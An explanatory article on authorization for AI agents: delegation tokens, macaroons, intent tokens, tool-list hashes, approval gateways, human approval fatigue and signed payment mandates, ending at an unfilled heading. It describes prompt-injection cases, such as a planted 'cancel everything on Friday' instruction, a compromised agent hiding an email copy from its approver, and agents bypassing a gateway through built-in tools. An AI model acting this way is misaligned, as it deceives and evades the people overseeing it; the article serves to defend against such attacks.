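To fetch one of Alice's files, the calendar server needs its own token for the files server. If that token contained only Alice's name, the files server couldn't tell whether Alice, her assistant or the calendar server was making the request. A *delegation token* records that one party acts for another, and within what limits. It restricts access only if the receiving service checks the request against that record. The designs below differ in how much information they give the service for this check.

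### Two hops of token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), describe how a program can swap one token for another at the authorization server. Suppose Alice's assistant calls the calendar server, which then calls the files server:

```
Token 1: the assistant calls the calendar server
  "sub": "alice"
  "aud": "https://calendar.example"
  "scope": "calendar.write files.read"
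  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }

Token 2: the calendar server calls the files server
  "sub": "alice"
  "aud": "https://files.example"
  "scope": "files.read"
  "act": { "sub": "calendar",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant" } }
```

To get token 2, the calendar server sends the authorization server token 1 and a separate token that identifies the calendar server. It also specifies the audience and scope it wants. If its policy allows the exchange, the authorization server signs the new token. The subject is still Alice. The outer "act" (for "actor") identifies the program acting for her now, and the inner one identifies the program that acted before it. If the calendar server doesn't identify itself, the new token may name only Alice, which the standard calls impersonation.

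The files server should check the signature, expiry, audience and scope, as it would for any token. To benefit from the new claim, it must also compare the outer "act" with a list of programs that may act for Alice. Without this check, the server treats token 2 as if Alice had sent it herself.

Even a careful server can't rely on the inner "act". Under the standard, only the current actor counts in access decisions, and earlier actors "remain informational only" (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*). Alice might want to let the calendar server read her files unless an outside assistant is behind the request. Token 2 contains the information needed for that rule, but the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path over several exchanges.

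The authorization server can also check which program is exchanging a token. Token 1 may include a "may_act" claim naming the program allowed to act for Alice next, so a thief who steals token 1 can't exchange it without also logging in as that program. But the thief can still use token 1 at the calendar server, even after the exchange, because exchanging a token does not cancel it, according to Descope, which sells login software.

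Each hop should also reduce what the next program can do, as when token 2 drops the permission to change the calendar. The files server can't confirm the reduction because it never receives token 1. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so a program can't work out whether one company's "files.read" allows more or less than another's "documents.view".

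*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes a possible attack on the delegation chain. The nested entries aren't individually signed, so someone with two genuine tokens could combine their entries into a chain that never happened. The authorization server's signature covers the whole token, so the attacker can't simply edit one and would probably have to find a server that combines tokens from two different jobs without checking that they belong together.

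McGuinness (2026), in the Internet-Draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token. In another Internet-Draft, from June, Prasad and colleagues define six types of actor chain, which differ in how much of the path they disclose and in whether the path is verified or only declared. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for chains of several hops.

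### Macaroons, which any holder can narrow

With token exchange, the assistant has to contact the authorization server whenever it wants to pass on less access than it has. It can narrow a *macaroon* without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed this credential for cloud services. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (which they call caveats) and a single HMAC value. The service holds a secret key K and starts the chain:

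```
s(0) = HMAC(K, id)
s(i) = HMAC(s(i-1), restriction i)
```

Each result becomes the key for the next step, and the macaroon contains only the last one.

Suppose the calendar server issues a macaroon for Alice's calendar at 14:00. Her assistant wants a second agent, the helper, to find a free afternoon, so the assistant's runtime adds two restrictions before handing the macaroon over:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "cal-7041")               calendar server
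s1 = HMAC(s0, "user = alice")           calendar server
s2 = HMAC(s1, "session = chat-301")     agent runtime
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10")           agent runtime

Handed to the helper: "cal-7041", the three restrictions, s3
```

When the helper calls, the calendar server uses the identifier to look up K, recomputes the chain from the listed restrictions and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction, so it has to refuse a macaroon containing one it can't interpret. This is safer than the JWT default of ignoring unknown claims.

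If the helper deletes the time restriction from the list to keep working after 14:10, the server computes only as far as s2 and requires that value. The helper has only s3, and it cannot in practice recover s2 because s2 is the HMAC key that produced s3. Changing 14:10 to 18:00 also requires s2, and removing the session restriction requires s1. The helper can add a restriction, for example with s4 = HMAC(s3, "operation = read"), but adding "time < 18:00" does not extend the deadline because the earlier limit still applies.

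This protection fails if the helper ever obtains an earlier value. For example, if the runtime writes s1, which it received from the calendar server, to a log that the helper can read, the helper can start from s1 and omit both of the runtime's restrictions.

The narrowed macaroon is also still a bearer credential, so Bob could copy it from the helper's log at 14:04 and try to use it. If the calendar server requires a separate login from every caller, it can compare Bob's account with "user = alice" and refuse him. If the macaroon is the only credential, the server can't check the user's name against anything else, and the restriction only determines whose calendar Bob can open. The session restriction is equally weak if the server reads the chat's name from the request, because Bob can copy "chat-301" from the macaroon. The time limit is the only restriction certain to stop him, and it takes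 effect six minutes after he copies the macaroon.

Birgisson and colleagues' main answer is a restriction that another service has to confirm. For example, the calendar server could require fresh proof from Alice's login service that she is logged in on the device making the request. Bob can't get that proof with the macaroon alone, but if he also copies a recent proof, he may be able to use both until the proof is too old.

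Another option is for the runtime to tie the macaroon to the helper's private key before handing it over. Bob's copy would then be useless without that key. Madden (2024) lists several standard OAuth fields that can serve as restrictions in a macaroon, including "cnf", which ties a token to a private key.

Madden also gives reasons not to use macaroons, including that they have no standard and that few people like a widely used library for them. Another drawback is that only a service with K can check the chain. This suits a calendar server that issues its own macaroons. It is less convenient when a separate authorization server issues them, because the calendar server must ask that server about each one or share its key. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this problem.

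### Agentic JWT

The name "assistant" in an "act" claim labels a program but doesn't identify its instructions or tools, and several agents in one application often share that name. An agent that should only read code can then use the same token as an agent that changes it. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes giving each agent its own token for each step of a task.

Developers first register every agent with the authorization server, which stores a checksum:

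```
checksum = hash(prompt template, tools, configuration)
```

The tools part covers each tool's name, inputs and description. The developers also register *workflows*, which set out the steps the agents may take and their order. When an agent needs to call an outside service, a small library inside the application, called the *shim*, sends the agent's checksum and current step to the authorization server. If they match the registered records, the server signs an *intent token*. An invented one for Alice's assistant might contain:

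```
"sub": "assistant_app"
"aud": "https://calendar.example"
"exp": 1791381600
"intent": {
  "workflow_id": "arrange_meeting"
  "workflow_step": "find_free_time"
  "executed_by": "calendar_agent"
  "delegation_chain": ["planner", "calendar_agent"]
}
"agent_proof": { "agent_checksum": "sha256:5e1c..." }
"cnf": { "jkt": "Qm7x..." }
```

The last line ties the token to one agent's private key. The agent signs each request with that key, much as a DPoP client does, so Bob can't use a token he finds in a log. Another agent in the same application shouldn't be able to use the token either, but the agents run in one process, so this depends on the shim keeping their keys separate.

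The delegation chain is more useful than nested "act" claims because the authorization server checks the chain's integrity and the current workflow step before signing. The calendar server could therefore refuse a request that did not start with the planner.

The "intent" identifies a registered workflow, which may not match what Alice intended. She types a request, a model turns it into a plan, and the shim reports which workflow the application is following. The authorization server signs the workflow's name. Alice signs nothing, and her words don't appear in the token. If the model misunderstands her and starts the wrong workflow, that workflow can still get a valid token. Goswami's sample token names the application as its subject and doesn't identify a human user. A company that wanted to know who made the request would have to add a field for the user.

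Most of the values also come from the shim, which runs on the client's machine. Goswami has the shim send a checksum of its own code so that servers can detect a modified copy. But the official checksum isn't secret, so a modified shim could send it too, and the server would again be trusting an unverified claim from the client. Goswami also offers an optional check by trusted hardware, which would be much stronger because it wouldn't rely on the shim's own report.

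Goswami built a prototype in Python and tried it on an application that finds and repairs vulnerable software packages. One agent supervises, a second plans, a third classifies the packages and a fourth repairs them. The fourth needs permission to change code on GitHub. GitHub doesn't support intent tokens, so a proxy checked them instead. Goswami ran the same attacks first with ordinary OAuth tokens and then with intent tokens.

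The paper claims that the prototype blocked every threatening request. It gives the added delay as under one millisecond in one place and under two milliseconds in another. It does not report the number of trials or include a table of timings, and it leaves the full results to a later journal article. The prototype is therefore evidence that the design can be built, but not yet of how well it withstands an attacker.

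### When the tools change during a task

An agent that uses MCP fetches its list of tools while it runs, and a server can add a tool or reword a description at any time. Under Goswami's design, the developers must then register the agent again. The paper is unclear about whether the system would detect the change. In one passage, the shim computes the checksum at each token request, but in another it retrieves a value computed at start-up. If it uses the start-up value, an agent could gain a new tool and continue to get tokens under its old checksum.

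Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this *silent capability escalation*. One example is an agent approved for writing and testing code that later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, while its credentials remain valid. Zhou's answer is to put a hash of the complete tool list into the agent's certificate:

```
H = SHA-256(name, version, code hash and permissions of every tool)
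```

Whenever the agent asks for access to a credential, the verifier recomputes this hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access if the hash has changed. After any change to its tools, the agent therefore needs a new certificate approved by a person or organisation. New messages and memories don't affect the hash, because Zhou distinguishes between what influences an agent's choices and the tools that determine what it can do.

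The verifier has to get the current tool list from a source other than the agent, because a compromised agent could submit the old list. One of Zhou's demonstrations uses a proxy between the agent and its tools, which is a sensible place for the check.

Zhou tested the system on a research assistant made of a coordinator and four other agents, with real calls to Claude models. It detected all seven attacks tried on it:

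| Attack | How the system detected it |
|---|---|
| An agent gains a new tool | The tool is not on the approved list |
| Someone replaces a tool's code | The hash differs |
| An agent uses a different model | The certificate contains another model's name |
| An agent delegates without authority | It has no valid chain of certificates |
| An agent delegates too many times | The chain exceeds its limit |
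| Someone edits the log | The log's chain of hashes breaks |
| An agent returns output its model did not produce | Running the model again gives a different answer |

In 90 runs without attacks, covering 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute, or less than 0.02 per cent. Writing the log took most of that time.

These results are good on overhead but weaker on security. Each attack breaks a rule the system was built to check, so the seven detections mainly show that the checks work as designed. Zhou tested nine other attack scenarios only with automated unit tests, and says these confirm that the algorithms work, not that the system resists real attackers. The system does not block prompt injection, but its log helps an investigator trace the planted text afterwards.

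The work this creates for people is harder to estimate. Zhou calculates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each takes under 100 microseconds. But if a person has to approve every change, one agent needs ten reviews a week. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions in advance and renewing short-lived certificates automatically. Both save work by letting some new code in without a fresh review, which the hash was supposed to prevent.

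### What a configuration hash tells a verifier about behaviour

A matching hash is evidence that an agent has its approved instructions and tools. It doesn't show which tool the agent will use next, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

Zhou measured some of this variation by giving nine models the same prompts repeatedly, with the sampling temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. One measure was the share of character positions at which two answers matched. It averaged 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Across all nine models, the average was 0.538 for answers from the same model and 0.114 for answers from different models.

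These scores probably exaggerate the differences, since one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. A measure of shared words gave a higher average of 0.710. Zhou also compared text rather than tool calls, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unchanged agent takes a different action.

Goswami's checksum covers the prompt template but not the text that fills its gaps, which comes from the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Including that text would change the checksum with almost every request, but leaving it out means the checksum can't detect an instruction planted there. For example, a meeting invitation could contain "cancel everything on Friday", and the agent's checksum, key and workflow step would all still be correct. Goswami proposes rules for what may fill each gap, but has not tested them across a range of real situations.

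Zhou supplements the hash by replaying some of the agent's work. The verifier runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the answers. If a substitute model gives a noticeably different answer to a fraction e of prompts, it passes n random checks with probability (1 - e)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 1 per cent gives

```
e = 1 - 0.01^(1/n)
```

After 50 successful checks, a verifier can be 99 per cent confident that e is no more than about 9 per cent. After 200, the limit is 2.3 per cent. This is reassuring if the concern is a cheaper model producing worse work, but an attacker who needs a different answer on only one invoice can stay well below either limit. The method also works poorly for models whose answers vary a lot. The best threshold Zhou found for character matches was 0.146, and Kimi K2.5's answers scored barely higher on average when compared with each other,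 so many of its genuine answers would fail.

Replay tests which model ran, not whether the model did what Alice wanted. If the model obeyed a planted instruction the first time, it may well obey it again when the verifier repeats the same input.

The hash is more informative about what an agent can't do. If the approved tools can read a calendar but not send email, a planted instruction can't make the agent send email through them. Zhou concedes that this reasoning fails for tools that run code or shell commands, because the hash records that the agent can run code but not what the code will do. Zhou proposes either confining these tools to a sandbox or monitoring them as they run, which may take at least as much computing as the agent itself.

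Even a narrow tool can do harm with the wrong inputs. A refund tool with an approved hash can still pay 800 pounds to a customer who is owed 80, and a service can catch that only by checking the individual call.

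## Checking each tool call against a verified person

Two designs check individual tool calls from outside the agent runtime and connect each one to a verified person. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the agent's keys to a separate program, which asks a person to approve the riskiest actions. Neither relies on the runtime's own permission checks, because an attacker who takes over the runtime can disable them.

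### One call through aiAuthZ

Suppose Alice owns a workspace where an agent manages files, and Bob is a guest there. Each has a secret key, which the gateway also holds, and a role. Alice asks the agent to delete an old draft:

```
1. Alice's software sends her message with a tag
   tag = HMAC(Alice's key,
              enc("alice", "chat-301", SHA-256(message), nonce, time))

2. The gateway checks the tag and records the message as "msg-88"

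3. The agent runtime sends the gateway a tool call
   session "chat-301", message "msg-88"
   delete_file("/reports/draft.txt")

4. The gateway checks the message, Alice's role, the path
   and the rate limit, then answers "allow" or "deny"
```

In step 2, the gateway rejects a message if its timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds (the default limit) or if the gateway has already seen the nonce.

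The runtime has its own token, which identifies the software, not the user. To act for Alice, it must reference the session's *active message*, which is the latest message the gateway has verified. An active message expires after a set time, so the agent can use its tools only for a limited period after a person writes to it.

The gateway checks the person's role first. The default policy reserves shell, file and email tools for owners, so the gateway would refuse the same deletion from Bob even if he wrote "Alice says it's fine". After the role check, the gateway checks the call's arguments against lists of forbidden paths, permitted web addresses and permitted recipients.

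By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the runtime carries out the action. In an optional, safer setup, the gateway is also a secret broker and fetches a credential only after allowing the call.

The gateway never compares Alice's message with the tool call. An owner may delete any file that the policy doesn't protect, so a call to delete the final report would also pass under "msg-88". If a planted instruction misleads the agent while it is working for Alice, only her permissions limit the damage. Because the tag is a MAC, the gateway's log can't prove to an outsider that Alice sent a message.

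### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had email, files and shell access. Each model ran each scenario five times and failed it if any run produced a dangerous tool call. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool.

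That last result follows from the set-up, as Kodathala acknowledges. The caller was never the owner, and the policy allowed only owners to use the dangerous tools.

A comparison on nine cases from the same study is better evidence that identifying the sender helps. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, an attacker posed as the owner and asked for something the owner was allowed to do. A policy that doesn't take the sender's identity into account has to allow such a request from both people or from neither. A third version, with delegation tokens but no argument rules, blocked none, though such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the rival designs instead of running the original software.

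The gateway did less well on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. Kodathala ran 20 combinations of task and attack on each of two models. No attack succeeded against either model, even without the gateway. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it did this using a list of known payees rather than by verifying the sender. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100 to 80 per cent.

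Kodathala reports an added delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. This figure appears to exclude the network trip to the gateway, which is unavoidable when the gateway runs on another machine.

The larger practical problem is that an agent may be able to act without going through the gateway. In tests with two runtimes that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The operator has to disable the built-in tools or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Keeping all credentials at the gateway also helps, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to log in with.

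### When two people's requests overlap

Kodathala gives two conflicting rules for shared sessions. In one passage, the active user is whoever last sent a verified message. In another, the first verified message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else.

The first rule is dangerous in a shared chat. Suppose Bob, a guest, asks the agent at 10:00 to delete "/reports/final.txt", which guests may not do. The agent spends a minute reading the folder, and at 10:01 Alice writes "Good morning". Her message is now the active one, so the runtime has to cite it when the agent tries to delete the file. The gateway looks up Alice's role and allows the call. If Alice had asked for the deletion and Bob had then said good morning, the gateway would have refused her request because of his role.

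The stricter rule prevents this by giving Alice and Bob separate sessions, but the runtime then has to track whose request each tool call serves. If one model reads both people's messages in a single conversation, the runtime could easily send a deletion Bob requested under Alice's session. The gateway would not detect the error, because it doesn't compare calls with messages.

A safer arrangement would run each request as a separate job and fix its session and message when the job starts. This still conflicts with the active-message rule if Alice writes again while her first job is running. The gateway would then reject calls that cite her first message, and if the runtime cited the second, the log would link the deletion to a message that may be unrelated. Accepting any unexpired message from the same user would fix that. Kodathala's experiments don't include overlapping requests, so it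 is unclear how the software handles them.

### One approval through the Agent Authenticator

Ganesan starts with the *passkey*, a key pair that replaces a website password. The private key stays on the user's device, often in secure hardware. Each site has its own key, and the browser determines which site a signature is for, so a fake site can't collect a signature that works on the real one. But a person has to confirm every use, for example with a fingerprint, so an agent can't use a passkey by itself.

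In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator keeps the agent's keys in the computer's secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The runtime takes the service's address from the connection it has opened, as a browser would. The model can therefore issue a request to publish software but can't choose the address that goes into the signature.

Alice first signs a *mandate* with her own passkey. An invented one might say:

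```
agent key    7Ya2...
service      packages.example
may do       read, publish
ask first    publish
expires      14 November 2026
```

The agent can then read from the service without asking her again. When it wants to publish version 2.1 of her software, this happens:

1. The runtime connects to packages.example, which sends a random challenge.
2. The authenticator checks the mandate and finds that publishing needs Alice's approval.
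3. It sends a summary of the action to her phone.
4. Alice approves, and her passkey signs a hash that covers the address, the challenge, the mandate, a counter and the action.
5. The authenticator signs with the agent's key for this service.
6. The service checks both signatures, the mandate and the counter, and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key, as in DPoP.

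The service accepts each challenge only once, so nobody can reuse Alice's approval. It also cannot make her signature itself, though it can make an aiAuthZ tag.

Ganesan doesn't specify how much the "action" field has to contain. If it gives only the name and version, the agent could upload a different file under the same approval. The service must restrict the token in step 6 to the approved action, because tying the token to a key only limits who can use it.

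Ganesan has specified the Agent Authenticator but has not built or measured a full version, and the security analysis is informal. The paper examines five real incidents and concludes that the design would have blocked or contained each one. In one incident, a worm stole credentials and used them to publish infected copies of its victims' software. The design would have required a person to approve every release, so the paper's conclusion about the worm depends partly on that person noticing something wrong.

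Ganesan also identifies a weakness on ordinary computers. The authenticator is supposed to sign only for programs it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request. Someone with administrator access can defeat the check.

### Deleting the wrong file

An approval must cover the exact arguments of a call. Suppose the agent asks Alice for permission to delete "draft.txt", and the runtime records only that she has approved one use of `delete_file`. A planted instruction then makes the agent delete "final.txt". The runtime finds an unused approval for that tool and allows the call. When the agent tries to delete "draft.txt", the approval has already been used, so the runtime refuses the one deletion Alice wanted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the same sequence formally, with an email in place of the file.

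aiAuthZ can't prevent this because it has no step in which a person approves a particular action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, add one in a new gateway called ASU. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
Alice approves
  d  = H(enc("delete_file", "/reports/draft.txt",
             "chat-301", nonce, expiry))

The agent later asks for
  d' = H(enc("delete_file", "/reports/final.txt",
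             "chat-301", nonce, expiry))
```

The two hashes differ, so the gateway rejects the second call. Alice's phone signs a value that includes the hash, and the gateway executes the copy of the call it stored when it asked her, so the agent can't change the arguments afterwards.

Kodathala and colleagues tried four attacks after an approval, such as changing the arguments or using the approval twice. All four succeeded every time against an approval that didn't name the action, and none succeeded against ASU. A formal proof supports this result, assuming that the approver reads the trusted part of the screen, the screen is accurate, and nobody else can register a passkey in the approver's name.

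Many existing tools don't bind approvals this way. The same researchers audited ten agent runtimes and could test this property in eight. Three executed only the approved call, and in one, only someone who could edit its stored sessions could change the call. In the other four (LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI), the arguments could change between approval and execution. In five of the runtimes, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval work twice.

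Even an exact path may not identify the intended file. "draft.txt" could be a *symbolic link*, a file-system entry that points to another file, and an attacker could redirect it to the final report after Alice approves. To prevent this, ASU finds the file the link points to before computing the hash, but this works only if the gateway itself carries out the deletion.

Such changes have caused real vulnerabilities. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) collected 17 published security advisories in which software went beyond what someone had approved. In five, the approval remained valid after a script, link, setting or similar item had changed. In the other 12, the software did more from the start than the approval named, displayed or recorded.

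If a deletion fails, the agent may try again. *Agenra* (2026), another design with single-use approvals, treats the approval as used even if the tool fails, so Alice has to approve the retry. This is inconvenient for her, but it is safer when an error message leaves it unclear whether the first attempt worked.

### What the approver sees

Binding the arguments doesn't help if Alice misunderstands what she is approving. Her passkey signs a hash without showing her what the hash represents, so she has to rely on the text on her screen, which may be false if the agent wrote it.

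In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which is compromised, adds a hidden copy to another address but describes only the email to the boss. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had produced from the actual arguments. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 per cent from the agent's descriptions and 98 per cent from the cards.

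The cards also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests. Placeholder text used in place of real messages caused most of these refusals. Without the refusals it caused, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. The study had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would catch the hidden copy.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use show people a raw command on one line. That line may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script.

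### How carefully people read approval prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3 per cent of the time.

This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because one of the seven was a phone call to confirm a flight, which most people would probably welcome and 88 per cent approved. Without it the rate falls to 32 per cent. However, 35 per cent approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the agent to delete. The prompts described each action in plain language, so technical wording can't explain that approval. Since the day was simulated, participants had nothing of their own to lose and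 may have been less careful than usual.

Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among everyone else. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one or had seen a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how much people used agents.

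Some of this is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention as the prompts keep coming. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

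A more informative test used dangerous commands. The website Hyrax, summarising Anthropic's data, reports that human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced human review with its own software, so independent researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the exact rates. The decline within a session, however, matches what the practitioners described.

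### Asking less often, or asking a model

Ganesan proposes prompting the person only about the actions listed in the mandate and showing them exactly what they are signing. He leaves open whether people will read these prompts carefully and calls for user studies.

Yan tested a similar idea by having 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, a higher rate than people who were prompted every time, so fewer prompts did not make them more careful. The comparison is less reliable because some of the 35 joined after random assignment had ended.

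ASU also limits how often an agent can ask for approval, allowing one open request per session and locking the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, an agent that kept asking got a harmful action approved 45 to 60 per cent of the time with these limits and every time without them. The simulated approver's error rates were assumptions, so the results show that limits can help but don't measure how much they would help with real people.

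In those experiments, using a phone worked no measurably better than a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer. But the researchers never gave the attacker control of that computer's screen, which is when a separate device should matter most.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has instead had a model review actions by default in several Claude Code plans. Hyrax reports that the model had a catch rate of 89 per cent on the same 1,053 commands, with no decline over a session. This looks like a large improvement over tired users, but an automatic approval isn't evidence that a particular person agreed to an action. Under Microsoft's published design for approvals, which Kodathala and colleagues also tested, a model can give advice, but its answer doesn't count where the rules require a human.

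## Signed mandates for purchases made by agents

Alice can approve each action only while she is available. She may want her agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops, which could happen at three in the morning. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025, lets her sign the conditions of a purchase in advance. The agent can then buy without asking her, and the shop and the payment companies check the purchase against what she signed.

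Version 0.2 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in April 2026, added purchases made without the user present. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Descriptions of the first version, such as IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, mention "intent" and "cart" mandates, but version 0.2 uses different ones. The merchant receives a *checkout mandate*, which covers what the agent may buy, and the payment companies receive a *payment mandate*, which covers what it may pay. Each can be *closed*, for one specific basket, or *open*, for a basket the agent hasn't found yet.

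### Who signs what

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is infeasible, so everyone must treat agents as potential attackers. The agent drafts the mandates, but they are shown to Alice on a *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, for example in a phone's wallet app.

When Alice is present, a purchase goes like this:

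1. The merchant signs the finished checkout, which lists the items and the total.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and puts a hash of the signed checkout in both.
3. The trusted surface shows Alice the mandates, and she approves and signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the *credential provider*, the company that holds her card details. It checks the mandate and returns a payment token.
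5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the hash with the checkout it signed.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.

The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary web checkout can often replace this procedure, because Alice sees the final basket either way.

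The mandates matter more when Alice is away. In that case, she signs open mandates, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. A verifier receives both sets of mandates, so it can trace the purchase from the agent's signature back to Alice's approval.

Alice can sign on her own device if her bank or another issuer has given it a credential with its own key, but AP2 also lets the company behind the agent sign for her after she agrees on that company's screen. The merchant then has to trust the company's claim that she agreed.

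### Shoes for under $120 before Friday

On Monday Alice asks her agent to buy running shoes for under $120 before Friday. She likes two models and trusts two shops. Simplified, the open mandates she signs look like this:

```
Open checkout mandate
  line_items                   one of "runner_blue" or "runner_grey"
  allowed_merchants            shoes.example, sports.example
  cnf                          the agent's public key
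  exp                          Thursday 23:59

Open payment mandate
  amount_range                 max 11999, USD
  allowed_payees               shoes.example, sports.example
  allowed_payment_instruments  card ending 4242
  execution_date               not after Thursday 23:59
  reference                    hash of the open checkout mandate
  cnf                          the agent's public key
  exp                          Thursday 23:59
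```

On Wednesday night shoes.example cuts the blue pair to $104, plus $9 for delivery. It signs a checkout for $113, and the agent signs the closed mandates:

```
h = SHA-256(checkout signed by shoes.example)

Closed checkout mandate
  checkout_hash       h
  sd_hash             hash of the open checkout mandate

Closed payment mandate
  transaction_id      h
  payee               shoes.example
  payment_amount      11300, USD
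  payment_instrument  card ending 4242
  sd_hash             hash of the open payment mandate
```

The credential provider may pass the payment mandates on to the card network, which must also check them. The network verifies the signature on the open mandate, takes the agent's public key from it, and uses that key to verify the closed mandate. It checks that "sd_hash" matches the open mandate. Then it tests each condition, for example that 11,300 cents is no more than 11,999. If it finds a condition it doesn't recognise, it must reject the purchase, as a service must with an unknown restriction in a macaroon.

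| The purchase is tied to | By | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | The signature on the open mandates | Merchant and payment companies |
| Her agent | "cnf" | Merchant and payment companies |
| The merchant | "allowed_merchants", "allowed_payees" | Merchant and payment companies |
| The basket | "line_items", "checkout_hash" | Merchant |
| The amount | "amount_range" | Payment companies |
| The time | "exp", "execution_date" | Merchant and payment companies |

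The payment companies don't need to know what Alice bought, because the payment mandate contains only a hash of the checkout. In a dispute, that hash shows which basket the payment was for.

AP2's standard conditions don't capture all of Alice's request. "Before Friday" limits when the agent can pay, but no standard condition covers when the shoes arrive. The item condition takes product numbers, so the agent has to turn "running shoes" into a list of them before Alice signs. AP2 defines the spending limit in whole cents, but one example in its documentation gives it as 100.50. A programmer who mixed up dollars and cents would get the limit wrong by a factor of 100.

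### Presenting the mandates again

In each case below, the signatures are valid and the verifier compares the signed fields with the current purchase. The last column shows whether the verifier must also keep a record of which mandates have already been used for a purchase.

| Attempted reuse | Do the signed fields stop it? | Is a record of past use needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presents the same closed mandates to shoes.example twice | No | Yes |
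| Someone presents them to sports.example | Yes, its checkout has a different hash | No |
| Shoes.example changes the basket after the agent signs | Yes, the hash changes | No |
| Bob copies the open mandates and fills a basket of his own | Yes, he lacks the agent's private key | No |
| The agent signs new closed mandates for a second basket | No | Yes |

A merchant will often catch the exact repeat because the order is already complete, but then its order book is serving as the record.

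The second basket is harder to catch. After buying the blue shoes for $113, the agent could buy the grey pair from sports.example for $109. Both purchases would meet every condition, but Alice would have spent $222 under a mandate she thought capped her spending at $119.99. Each shop sees only its own sale, so the credential provider or the card network, which can see both, has to keep a record of purchases made under the mandate.

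AP2 instead puts the duty on the agent, which must not sign a second purchase under an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping mandates. This reliance on the agent is odd in a protocol that treats agents as potential attackers. The suggested safeguard is for ordinary code to hold the agent's key and refuse the second signature, which should work against prompt injection but not against someone who controls the machine.

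The same documentation defines a condition for repeat purchases, such as a monthly order with a total budget of $1,000. A verifier can apply this condition only by keeping track of earlier payments. A company that can do that could also enforce single use, so it is hard to see why AP2 doesn't require it.

### The eBay replay simulation

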